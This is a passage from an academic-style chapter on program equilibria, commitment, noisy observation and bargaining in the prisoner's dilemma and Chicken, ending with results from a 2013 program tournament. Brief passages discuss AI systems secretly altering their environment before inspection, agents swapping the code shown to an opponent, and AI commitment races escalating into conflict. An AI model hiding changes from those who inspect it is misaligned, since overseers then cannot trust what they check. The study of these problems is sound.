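*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. In the game above, with 1 per cent noise, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99 per cent of the time. The follower produces little whenever the signal shows a large output, and about 49 per cent of the time when it shows a moderate one. A signal of moderate output is equally likely to be true or mistaken, so the follower can't dismiss it. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation.

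Huck and Müller found that people play much more like this than like Bagwell's equilibrium. They had 120 economics students play for money, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each of three noise levels. Each student played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders produced a lot in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a further session with 10 per cent noise, 11 leaders played ten rounds, and the number who produced a lot rose from 3 to 9.

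The main reason was that followers treated the signal as if it were the move, and the leaders learned to rely on that. Across the noisy sessions, followers saw a signal of large output 212 times and answered it with a moderate output only 16 times. Bagwell's prediction had some support in the first round when the noise was 10 per cent, before the players had gained experience.

Theorists have disagreed about how widely the perfect-observation outcome can be restored when observation is noisy. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in games with several leaders and followers, at least one perfect-observation outcome nearly always survives small noise approximately intact. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that even random choices don't restore the perfect-observation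 outcome when the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets its price. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several processes of learning or evolution and finds that only one always leads to the outcome that favours the leader. In typical cases the others end in Bagwell's equilibrium, even as the noise approaches zero.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) point out in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that Bagwell's follower is certain what the leader did before she looks, so looking tells her nothing. Real followers are rarely so certain, because they are unsure about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Any such doubt gives a follower a reason to attend to what she sees, and then the leader can gain by committing.

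None of these games is a prisoner's dilemma. In them, a follower wants to know the leader's output because her own best output depends on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob's best reply is to defect whatever Alice did, so Alice would have no first-mover advantage even if he saw her move perfectly, and adding noise takes no advantage away from her. Bagwell's result is good support for the general idea that influence requires observation, but it leaves open what makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma.

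### A perfect record isn't enough

If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT) and has made no binding commitment, he defects even when he has a flawless recording of Alice cooperating, like the neighbour in Hume's story who has already been helped. He would also defect if the recording showed her defecting, so it gives her no reason to cooperate. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, leave the prisoner's dilemma out of their analysis for this reason. They study players who predict an opponent's move to choose their own best reply, and in that game Bob's best reply is to defect whatever Alice does.

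The recording matters if Bob is bound to copy what it shows. In that case the three-step argument is correct, because without a recording he has nothing to copy.

### A record isn't necessary

Now suppose that Alice and Bob exchanged programs two days ago, that both programs are FairBots, and that neither player could change their program afterwards. Yesterday Alice's computer ran her program on Bob's code and carried out the result. Today Bob's computer runs his program on Alice's code.

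Bob's program looks for a proof that run(*A*, *B*) = cooperate, where *A* is Alice's program and *B* is his. The truth of this statement doesn't depend on when or whether anyone runs the code, or on whether anyone kept the result. The proof that two FairBots cooperate needs only the two programs' rules, so Bob's program finds it and cooperates. Alice's program found the matching proof about Bob's move yesterday, before he had made it, so both players cooperate and get 2.

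The table compares the three kinds of Bob, assuming that Alice knows which kind she faces. Her payoff comes first.

| Bob | Reliable record of Alice's move | No record |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound, and follows CDT | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bound to copy the record, and to defect if there is none | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot, against another FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Alice's code can fairly be called evidence of what she did, but the argument still fails, because it works only if "evidence" changes meaning between the first step and the second. If the word covers only traces that the move left behind, such as recordings and witnesses, the first step is false, because Bob's program responds to the code. If it covers anything that bears on what Alice did, the first step is true, but the second no longer follows from the lack of a record.

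Alice's code can replace a record of her move only to the extent that the code determined the move. If her program tosses a coin, Bob can work out the odds from the code but not how the coin landed. If her computer malfunctioned and carried out the wrong move, he can't learn that from a proof about her program.

### How accurate does Bob's prediction have to be?

Most players can't prove anything about each other, so suppose Bob can only predict Alice's move. He cooperates exactly when he predicts that she cooperated, and his prediction is correct with probability *a*, whichever move she made.

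As with a twin who matches her move with probability *a*, Alice's expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: 2*a*

Defect: *a* + 3(1 − *a*) = 3 − 2*a*

Cooperating is better when *a* is greater than 3/4. If *a* is 0.9, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. If *a* is 0.7, she expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Let *T* be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited. Then Alice does better by cooperating when

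*a* > (*T* − *S*) / [(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)].

In the million-dollar version of the twin dilemma, Bob has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. If exploiting a cooperator pays 10 instead of 3, he has to be right more than ten times in eleven.

Bob may be better at recognising one move than the other. *Inducible Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2012) allows for this in a model where one player has an imperfect detector and credibly commits to cooperate only if the detector signals cooperation. Let *p* be the chance that Bob recognises cooperation and *q* the chance that he recognises defection. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the paper's condition is that *p* + *q* must be at least 3/2. If Bob recognises 95 per cent of cooperators, he needs to catch only 55 per cent of defectors, but if he wrongly suspects a third of cooperators, he has to catch at least five defectors in six.

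In Bagwell's model, the follower is free to ignore her noisy signal of the leader's move, and in equilibrium she does. Bob is bound to act on his prediction, so his response still depends on Alice's move, and some noise only weakens that dependence.

Bob also gains from the arrangement. When Alice cooperates, he gets 2 if he predicts correctly and 3 if he wrongly defects, so he expects 3 − *a*, or 2.1 when *a* is 0.9. That is more than Alice's 1.8, and much more than the 1 he would get if she expected him to defect. His mistakes lower Alice's payoff, but they lower his own only if they become so common that she stops cooperating.

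Under causal decision theory (CDT), Alice should cooperate only if her choice can still affect Bob's prediction, as it can when he bases the prediction on a program she submits. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should cooperate even if he bases it on a model of her that he built last week.

### Why Bob shouldn't defect now that Alice has moved

Alice has already moved, and nothing Bob does today can change that. If he is confident that she cooperated, why shouldn't he defect and get 3 instead of 2, leaving her with 0?

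Alice's move depended on what she expected Bob to do. If Bob is the kind of player who would accept this argument for defecting, then an Alice who could predict him well expected him to defect and defected herself, so he gets 1. He gains the extra unit only if Alice wrongly expected him to cooperate.

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, gave an early version of this solution, with one player as leader and the other as follower. He noted that the prisoner's dilemma has the payoff structure of a Newcomb's problem for both players at once, and he resolved it by assuming that each can predict the other. Bob must be able to predict Alice, and Alice must predict that he will use that ability.

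She doesn't have to be certain that Bob follows his rule. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *c* that he does, and that otherwise he always defects. If his predictions are right with probability *a*, cooperating is worth 2*ac* and defecting is worth *c*(3 − 2*a*) + (1 − *c*). Cooperating is better when *c* is greater than 1/(4*a* − 2), which is 62.5 per cent if Bob's predictions are right 90 per cent of the time and 50 per cent if they are always right.

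This answer to the objection relies on something that keeps Bob to his rule today. There are two main candidates:

- **A binding program.** Bob submitted his program before Alice moved, she could read it, and he can't replace it now. CDT is enough for Bob here, as in any program game, but if he could submit a new program today, it would tell him to submit DefectBot.
- **A decision rule that favours the policy.** If Bob follows the version of FDT that compares whole policies, he asks which policy does best given that Alice was predicting it. Suppose she identifies his policy correctly with probability *m*, and cooperates only if she thinks he follows the rule. With *a* at 0.9, following the rule beats always defecting when *m* exceeds about 66 per cent.

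If Bob has neither of these defects, the objection describes him correctly. The case for cooperating without a record shows that a suitable Bob doesn't need evidence of Alice's move. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show that the people we meet are like him, or that we could tell if they were.

### Transparency maps

FairBot sees all of its opponent's code, while a player in the ordinary game sees none of it. Duclaux and colleagues describe the cases in between with transparency maps, which describe what each player's program learns about the other's.

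Take a finite set of programs that the players may submit, including CooperateBot and DefectBot. A program no longer receives its opponent's code. Instead, it receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might have submitted. Let τ₁(*B*) be the belief that Alice's program receives when Bob submits *B*, and τ₂(*A*) the belief that Bob's program receives when Alice submits *A*. The outcome is

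(run(*A*, τ₁(*B*)), run(*B*, τ₂(*A*))).

If each map assigns probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted, this is the program game with fully visible code. If a map gives the same belief for every program, the player learns nothing. Other maps might reveal only who wrote the program, or how it behaves in certain tests.

Duclaux and colleagues adapt the limited FairBot to this setting. For each opponent its belief allows, the new program checks for a proof that the opponent would cooperate if it knew which program it faced. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents that pass reaches a chosen threshold. If the belief assigns probability 0.8 to a cooperative program and 0.2 to DefectBot, it cooperates at a threshold of 0.7 and defects at 0.9. Unlike the original, the new program can be exploited. If the real opponent is a DefectBot that produces the same belief, a program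 with the 0.7 threshold cooperates and gets 0.

### The theorem on undetectable changes

What matters for cooperation is whether a player could act differently without the other learning anything different. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. Alice has undetectable changes if, for every program *A* she might submit, every belief her program might receive and every act *x*, there is a permitted program *A*′ such that:

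1. τ₂(*A*′) = τ₂(*A*), so Bob's program can't distinguish *A*′ from *A*.
2. *A*′ plays *x* when it receives that belief.

The definition for Bob is the same with the players exchanged. The theorem is:

If each player can make changes that the other cannot detect, program equilibria in which neither player randomises have exactly the same outcomes as equilibria without randomisation in the ordinary game.

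The proof has two halves. First, take a program equilibrium (*A*, *B*) in which Alice plays *x* and Bob plays *y*:

1. Let *x*′ be Alice's best reply to *y* in the ordinary game.
2. Since she has undetectable changes, some program *A*′ looks the same as *A* to Bob's program and plays *x*′ on the belief that her program receives about *B*.
3. If she switches to *A*′, Bob's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *y*. Alice now gets her payoff from (*x*′, *y*).
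4. Because (*A*, *B*) is an equilibrium, this switch can't raise her payoff. So *x* is already as good a reply to *y* as *x*′ is.
5. The same argument shows that *y* is a best reply to *x*. The pair (*x*, *y*) is therefore an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

For the second half, take any equilibrium (*x*, *y*) of the ordinary game. Let Alice submit the program that always plays *x*, and Bob the one that always plays *y*. If Alice switches programs, Bob's program still plays *y* whatever information it receives, so she can change only her own act, and *x* is already a best reply to *y*. The same is true for Bob, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

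The prisoner's dilemma has only one ordinary equilibrium, so under the theorem's condition both players defect. The same result holds if only one player, say Alice, has undetectable changes. The first four steps still apply to her, so she defects in every such program equilibrium. Bob can always get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, and he would get 0 by cooperating with a defector, so he defects too.

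Cooperation depends less on how much each program learns about its opponent than on what it learns. Suppose each program learns only which of a hundred programming languages its opponent uses. Players can write CooperateBot and DefectBot in any language, so they can switch to defection without changing what the other program learns, and both defect. Suppose instead that each program learns only whether its opponent belongs to a certain group. Every program in the group cooperates when it learns that its opponent is also a member, and defects otherwise. If both players submit members, they get 2 each. A player who switches to another member still cooperates, and one who switches to a program outside the group gets at most 1 because the opponent defects. This yes-or-no fact is enough for cooperation because it reliably indicates how the program acts.

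If Bob learns only how Alice's program behaves on a list of test inputs, she can change what it does on every other input without his noticing. Tests, like simulations, can hold her to the tested behavior only if her program can't distinguish them from the real game.

The theorem doesn't cover players who choose their programs at random. Van Damme and Hurkens found the same gap in Bagwell's argument. The theorem also doesn't guarantee cooperation when changes are detectable, because two DefectBots remain in equilibrium under every transparency map.

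### The code that Bob inspects must be the code that acted

The two-day example assumed that Alice couldn't change her program. Without that assumption, she could have run DefectBot yesterday, deleted it, and installed FairBot this morning. Bob's program would inspect FairBot, find a valid proof that FairBot cooperates, and cooperate. The proof would be about the wrong program, so Alice would get 3 and Bob would get 0.

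Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a similar problem for AI systems that redesign themselves so that others can understand them. Even a thorough examination afterwards would show only the system's current state, and making sure that the system had not secretly changed something in its environment beforehand would take considerable resources.

If Alice can swap her code without Bob detecting it, she can show him one program and run another. Bob then can't rely on the code he sees to predict her move, so both players defect in equilibrium, however carefully he reads it.

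Bob therefore needs some evidence, but evidence of which program Alice used is enough, even if he can't tell what it did. Alice could deposit her code with a referee who runs the deposited copy, as the computer does in Tennenholtz's program game. She can do this before she moves, and a single deposit can cover any number of unrecorded moves. Bob's check doesn't have to be perfect either. If it never wrongly accuses an honest player and catches a swapped program with probability *d*, Alice expects *d* + 3(1 − *d*) = 3 − 2*d* if she cheats and 2 if she is honest, so she does worse on average by cheating once *d* exceeds one half.

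An unrecorded move can therefore support cooperation, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook:

- Before she moved, Alice could predict well enough what policy Bob would follow.
- Bob's program or his decision rule keeps him to that policy after she has moved.
- Bob can predict her move accurately enough for the payoffs, which here means more than three times in four if he is equally good at recognising both moves.
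- His prediction is about the program or decision procedure that actually produced her move.

If Alice could have defected without changing anything Bob learns, the original argument is right and she had no reason to cooperate. A missing record puts her in that position only if Bob had no other information about what she would do.

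## Threats, early commitments and unequal bargains

A player who can bind herself to keep a promise can also bind herself to carry out a threat. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes this point about future AI systems. Credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but they also make threats more effective. Players who can read each other's programs may therefore reach an outcome that is bad for both, or good for only one.

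Two DefectBots, for example, are still in program equilibrium, but in the prisoner's dilemma players can easily leave this equilibrium. Alice loses nothing by switching from DefectBot to FairBot, because she gets 1 against Bob's DefectBot either way. Bob can then raise his payoff from 1 to 2 by switching to FairBot as well. Players have more trouble agreeing when several outcomes are better than mutual defection and they want different ones.

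### The folk theorem and an unequal split

Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem, program equilibria support every pair of payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least 1, the lowest payoff the other can force on them. These pairs include mutual cooperation but also many lopsided arrangements. For example, Alice might always cooperate while Bob cooperates with probability 0.6. Bob then averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and Alice averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

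To hold such an arrangement in place, Tennenholtz has both players submit the same text, which contains each player's part and the punishment for leaving it:

```
UnequalBot(X):
    if X is not an exact copy of this program:
        return defect
    if this program is playing for Alice:
        return cooperate
    with probability 0.6:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return defect
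```

If either player submits a different program, the other's copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Alice would otherwise get 1.2 and Bob 2.4, so neither can do better by switching alone. Alice doesn't need to check how Bob's random draw came out, because the code fixes the odds.

Bob could do even better by cooperating with probability *b* while Alice always cooperates. She then gets 2*b* and he gets 3 − *b*. She gets at least 1 as long as *b* is at least one half, so programs can support every split from 2 each to 1 for Alice and 2.5 for Bob. Moving between these splits always makes one player better off and the other worse off.

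The theorem doesn't determine which split the players will reach. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls this a weak point of the corresponding theorem for repeated games. The paper's solution, in which a leader commits to probabilities, leaves only some of the outcomes that can't be improved for both players at once.

### How the dilemma turns into Chicken

Players don't need matching code to run into this problem. Consider two relatives of FairBot that look for proofs about how likely their opponent is to cooperate:

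- **Flexible** always cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.6. Otherwise it defects.
- **Firm** cooperates with probability 0.6 if it finds a proof that its opponent is certain to cooperate. Otherwise it defects.

The table gives their average payoffs, with Row's first.

| | Column: Flexible | Column: Firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Flexible** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.4 |
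| **Row: Firm** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

The proofs follow from Löb's theorem whenever at least one player submits Flexible. If both submit Firm, both defect, because neither is certain to cooperate and a sound proof system can't prove that either is.

Choosing between these two programs is a game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player wants to be Firm against a Flexible opponent, but both do worst if both are Firm. Two Flexible programs are not in equilibrium, since either player could gain 0.4 by switching to Firm.

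FairBot protects the equal split by refusing any other. It requires its opponent to cooperate with certainty, so it defects against Firm and both players get 1. What FairBot should look for is obvious in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a game with many possible agreements, its programmer has to decide which one counts as cooperation. The argument from Löb's theorem works equally well for all of them. If Alice's program looks for a proof of one agreement and Bob's looks for a proof of another, both searches may fail.

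DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, the players agree on a better outcome and need only a way to reach it, which conditional commitments can provide. In a bargaining problem, they disagree about which of the better outcomes to aim for. Greater ability doesn't obviously help a player resolve that disagreement, because the other player may have become more able too.

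### The race to commit first

Suppose Bob binds himself to Firm and shows Alice his program before she has submitted hers. She gets 1.2 by submitting Flexible and 1 by submitting Firm or FairBot, so if she follows causal decision theory (CDT), she submits Flexible. Bob then gets 0.4 more than he would from the equal split. But if Alice also binds herself to Firm before learning of his commitment, each gets 1, half of what each would get if both submitted Flexible.

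This can happen even if neither player is foolish. Suppose Bob thinks that Alice will submit Flexible with probability *y* and Firm otherwise. He expects 1 + 1.4*y* from Firm and 1.2 + 0.8*y* from Flexible, so Firm is better when *y* is more than one third. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to submit either program, each expects 1.7 from Firm and 1.6 from Flexible, so both submit Firm and get 1. DiGiovanni points out more generally that conflict always looks wasteful in hindsight, but players who are unsure about each other can still find it worth risking.

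The forum post *The Commitment Races problem* describes how agents could end up racing to commit if they choose only by the expected consequences of each act and ignore how the situation arose. The post calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any threat they believe. Such an agent gains by committing before the other has settled on a policy. "Before" here refers to what each agent has learned when it chooses, which can differ from the order in time.

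The race rewards players for committing before they have thought carefully. In the post's example, two AI systems each commit early on to punishing bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Years later they meet and go to war over the difference, although each had only meant to protect itself. The post is tentative about how serious the problem is, but says the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

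One possible defence is to refuse to look at the other player's program, since a commitment loses its influence if the other player doesn't respond to it, as in Bagwell's game. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that a player can resist pressure by not simulating the other until after making its own commitment. Within days its author had found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. If Alice refuses to look, Bob can't exploit her reaction to his program, but she has to choose between Firm and Flexible without knowing his choice, which is how both players came to submit Firm above.

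### When the better predictor gets less

A player can lose this kind of contest by being too good at prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example, credited to Slepnev, in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

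One player is human. The other is an agent that can simulate the human completely and follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory (FDT) that chooses a policy without updating on what it observes. The human knows little about the theory but has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, and reasons as follows:

1. If I write 9, the agent will foresee it.
2. It will then get $1 by writing 1, and nothing by writing any other number.
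3. So it will write 1, and I can safely write 9.

The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1. The human could not have simulated the agent, and only had to know that it would predict the number and then make the best reply. (Writing 10 would be less safe, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote.)

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to a choice between 1 and 2, with a limit of 3 on the total. Suppose the agent writes 1 when it predicts that the human will write 2, writes 2 when it predicts a 1, and is right with probability *p*. The human always gets $1 by writing 1, and gets $2*p* on average by writing 2. Writing 2 is therefore better for the human whenever *p* is above one half, so predictions only slightly better than chance are enough to hurt the agent. Commenters pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's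 dilemma, and one added that a rock on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken.

The agent loses because it makes the best reply to whatever it predicts. If the human knew that the agent would write 5 regardless, the human would get $5 by writing 5 and nothing by writing 9. The versions of the theory worked out so far do not allow this policy, even though the theory ignores observations. The agent learns about the 9 by calculation, and these versions treat the results of calculations as settled facts. An agent could try to ignore those results as well, but it needs many of them to make good decisions, and there is no agreed rule for which to ignore.

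### Would functional decision theory refuse?

Yudkowsky and others think a sensible agent would not give in so easily. Under their proposal, which DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, an agent makes a fair demand and rejects unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. If $5 is fair and the other player demands $9, the agent accepts with a probability just below 5/9. The other player then expects slightly less than $5 from demanding $9, and would do better to ask for $5.

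Alice can use the same policy against Firm. When she sees that Bob has submitted Firm, she submits Flexible with a probability just below 5/7 and DefectBot otherwise. Bob then expects slightly less than 1 + 1.4 × 5/7 = 2, so he would have done better with Flexible. If Bob submits Firm anyway, Alice expects about 1.14, compared with 1.2 if she always submitted Flexible.

A follower of CDT who already faces Firm would take the 1.2. A follower of the version of FDT that chooses policies instead asks which policy would have done best, given that Bob was predicting it. She loses about 0.06 by refusing if Bob ignores her policy, and gains 0.8 if he responds to it by submitting Flexible. If every Bob would otherwise have submitted Firm, refusing does better on average if more than about one in fifteen responds.

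DiGiovanni objects that the Fair Policy prevents conflict only under one of two assumptions, and he finds neither plausible.

Alice doesn't choose her policy as a best reply to Bob's, because she doesn't want him to exploit her. She assumes he will choose his as a best reply to hers, but he may reason the same way she does and make an unfair demand no matter what she does.

The other assumption is that nearly all capable players will adopt the Fair Policy. If they have to commit before communicating, this assumption holds only if their decision procedures are linked, so that Alice's choice to be fair implies that Bob chooses the same. Even if both follow FDT, such a link isn't guaranteed. They may model the problem differently, attend to different evidence about each other, take different shortcuts in their calculations, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. A player who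 expects the other to give in also has a reason to weaken any link that exists.

He also argues that it does not help for both players to ignore what they learn about each other's demands. They are then back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each will make a high demand if they started confident that the other would yield.

One commenter replied that the Fair Policy doesn't need such a link. A player might read the other player's code and learn that the other will reject a high demand, or might expect most players to accept only a roughly fair split. DiGiovanni answered that a player who commits to a high demand can use the same argument, since the other player should then see the commitment and ask for less. He added that always insisting on fairness is risky if some players have already made such commitments.

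The Fair Policy seems a good choice for Alice if even a few opponents will respond to it, but DiGiovanni is right that it can't guarantee agreement, because two players who both follow it can still clash if they disagree about what is fair. He expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more players will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but he thinks the arguments for this are weaker than their proponents suppose.

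### Guards and inmates

The link can fail even between exact copies if they have different roles. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a case in which someone copies an agent, then makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role, and the two then play a prisoner's dilemma. The guard's payoffs are one unit higher throughout, and the inmate's payoff is listed first.

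| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula, the guard considers what would happen if the procedure gave different outputs for the input "I am the guard". The inmate's act is the procedure's output for a different input, and the two outputs can differ. The guard therefore treats the inmate's act as fixed, and gains by defecting whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons in the same way, so both defect and get −1 and 0 when they could have had 3 and 4.

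An agent that knew about the game in advance would want to commit to cooperating in either role. The post concludes that FDT doesn't endorse itself here, which is awkward because FDT's supporters make the same criticism of CDT.

A reader answered that the version of FDT that chooses policies avoids the problem, and the post's author accepted this. Before the roles are known, there are four policies to compare. If both roles are equally likely, their average payoffs are:

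| Policy | As inmate | As guard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The agent and its copy each choose to cooperate in both roles. This works because the copies start from the same position and can rank the policies by a single average. Two players who have always had different interests don't share a starting point, so they can't use the repair to decide how to divide a gain.

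### Partial remedies

A program could punish small departures from cooperation less severely than large ones. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how to treat an opponent who cooperates 95 per cent of the time. If Bob does this and Alice always cooperates, he gets 2.05. She can bring him down to 2 by cooperating 97.5 per cent of the time, which is much milder than FairBot's response of always defecting. But if she held every opponent to 2, she would cooperate with DefectBot half the time and get 0.5. She needs a harsher rule for serious defectors, and the other player may not agree about where it should begin.

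Yudkowsky has also proposed a way for players with different ideas of fairness to avoid a complete breakdown. Each starts with the outcome they consider fair and then lists concessions, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), where the first number is their own payoff. Each concession lowers that player's own payoff and leaves the other player slightly worse off than the original offer did. The two lists should meet at an outcome that wastes some of the possible payoff but is better than conflict. Because the concessions shrink the total payoff, neither player gains by exaggerating what they consider fair.

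DiGiovanni points out that a player may refuse to take part in the procedure. If Bob is confident that Alice will back down, he may worry that agreeing to it would make her bolder, since she would know that a disagreement could no longer hurt her much. Alice could promise not to demand more if he joins, but Bob could check that promise only if he knew what she would have demanded had he stayed out.

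Other proposals try to make a clash less harmful without changing the players' demands. An agent adopts a surrogate goal by deliberately coming to care about something harmless, so that anyone who threatens it can target that instead of what it originally valued. If the other player carries out the threat, little of real value is lost. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. Oesterheld later developed a more general version called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how the players bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

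Alice and Bob could try this by agreeing that if both submit Firm, each program will cooperate 10 per cent of the time instead of always defecting. A clash would then give them 1.1 each instead of 1. If they submit the same programs as before, neither loses and both sometimes gain. But a milder clash also makes Firm more tempting. Bob would now prefer it whenever he thought the probability of Alice submitting Flexible was above one fifth, whereas before it had to be above one third. To keep the full benefit, both have to go on choosing as if a clash still gave them only 1 each, and each needs some assurance that the other will. Even then, the agreement only makes a clash less bad and doesn't settle which of them should get the larger share.

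## What programs and language models do when they can read each other

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament that let people try the program game. Since then, researchers have simulated populations of programs and had language models write or interpret the strategies.

### The 2013 tournament

In a prisoner's dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong, each entrant wrote one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "cooperate" or "defect". Each program played every other program once, for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector.

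Mennen's report, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, lists 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. None of these three programs looked at the opponent's code. Sy's program defected at random 80% of the time, and the other two cooperated half the time. Each program played 20 matches, so each would have scored 40 points if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. The average score was 29.4.

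Several of the more ambitious programs ran their opponent's code to see what it would do. This works badly against a program that acts at random, because that program may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match.

The random programs were also lucky. Three people had submitted CooperateBots, which behave identically but scored 24, 26 and 28 points by chance. When a reader ran the tournament another hundred times, an entrant called Quinn came first with an average of 37.1, and selbram came second with 36.2. Sy dropped to third, and the two coin-tossers dropped to sixth and seventh.

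Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against every other program. Some entrants had decided to trust any program that cooperates with CooperateBot, and Quinn wanted to fool them. The program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. The delay didn't improve Quinn's score, and it made sense only because the prize went to whoever came first. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* points out that tournaments usually reward rank, although paying people in proportion to their points would be more principled.

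Selbram meant the program to copy the moves of opponents that simulated it properly, but it defected every time in the original run. It scored 34 points, which implies that seven of its twenty opponents cooperated with it. Another participant checked those opponents and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot.

Programming mistakes contributed too. One entrant's variation on PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it unchanged.

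Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, cites the tournament as evidence that analysing an opponent's code failed thoroughly. That seems right about the attempts to cooperate. But the two top programs in the reruns used the opponent's code, and both scored well mainly by defecting against programs that cooperated with them.

### Which of eight programs survive

Duclaux and colleagues took three programs from the 2013 tournament (DBot, OBot and EBot) and added five others, including DUPOC, the version of FairBot with a limited proof search.

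| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with either CooperateBot or a program that copies its move |
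| DUPOC | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CUPOD | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it |

The payoffs in this study are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Players may choose their programs at random. The study finds 21 "extreme" equilibria, which are the corner points of the set of equilibria. All the others are mixtures of these. They fall into three groups:

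| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 | DUPOC, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with a probability of at least one in nine. A short calculation shows why. Suppose your opponent submits CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t*, and DUPOC otherwise. These three all cooperate with one another, so you get 2 by submitting any of them. There are two tempting alternatives:

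- DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, for an average of 3*c*. It stays unattractive only if *c* is at most 2/3.
- OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DUPOC, for an average of 2*c* + 3*t*. This must also be at most 2.

Together these conditions limit *c* + *t* to 8/9, leaving at least 1/9 for DUPOC. Without DUPOC, *c* and *t* would have to add up to 1, and one of the two alternatives would always score higher than cooperating. TitForTatBot can't sustain cooperation by itself, because OBot passes its test by cooperating with CooperateBot and then defects against TitForTatBot.

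Programs may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists, so the study also simulates populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average become more common. All 1,000 starting populations, drawn at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation. DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 populations, and DUPOC was the only survivor in eight. DUPOC's final share of the population ranged from 15 to 100 per cent.

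### How much can eight programs show?

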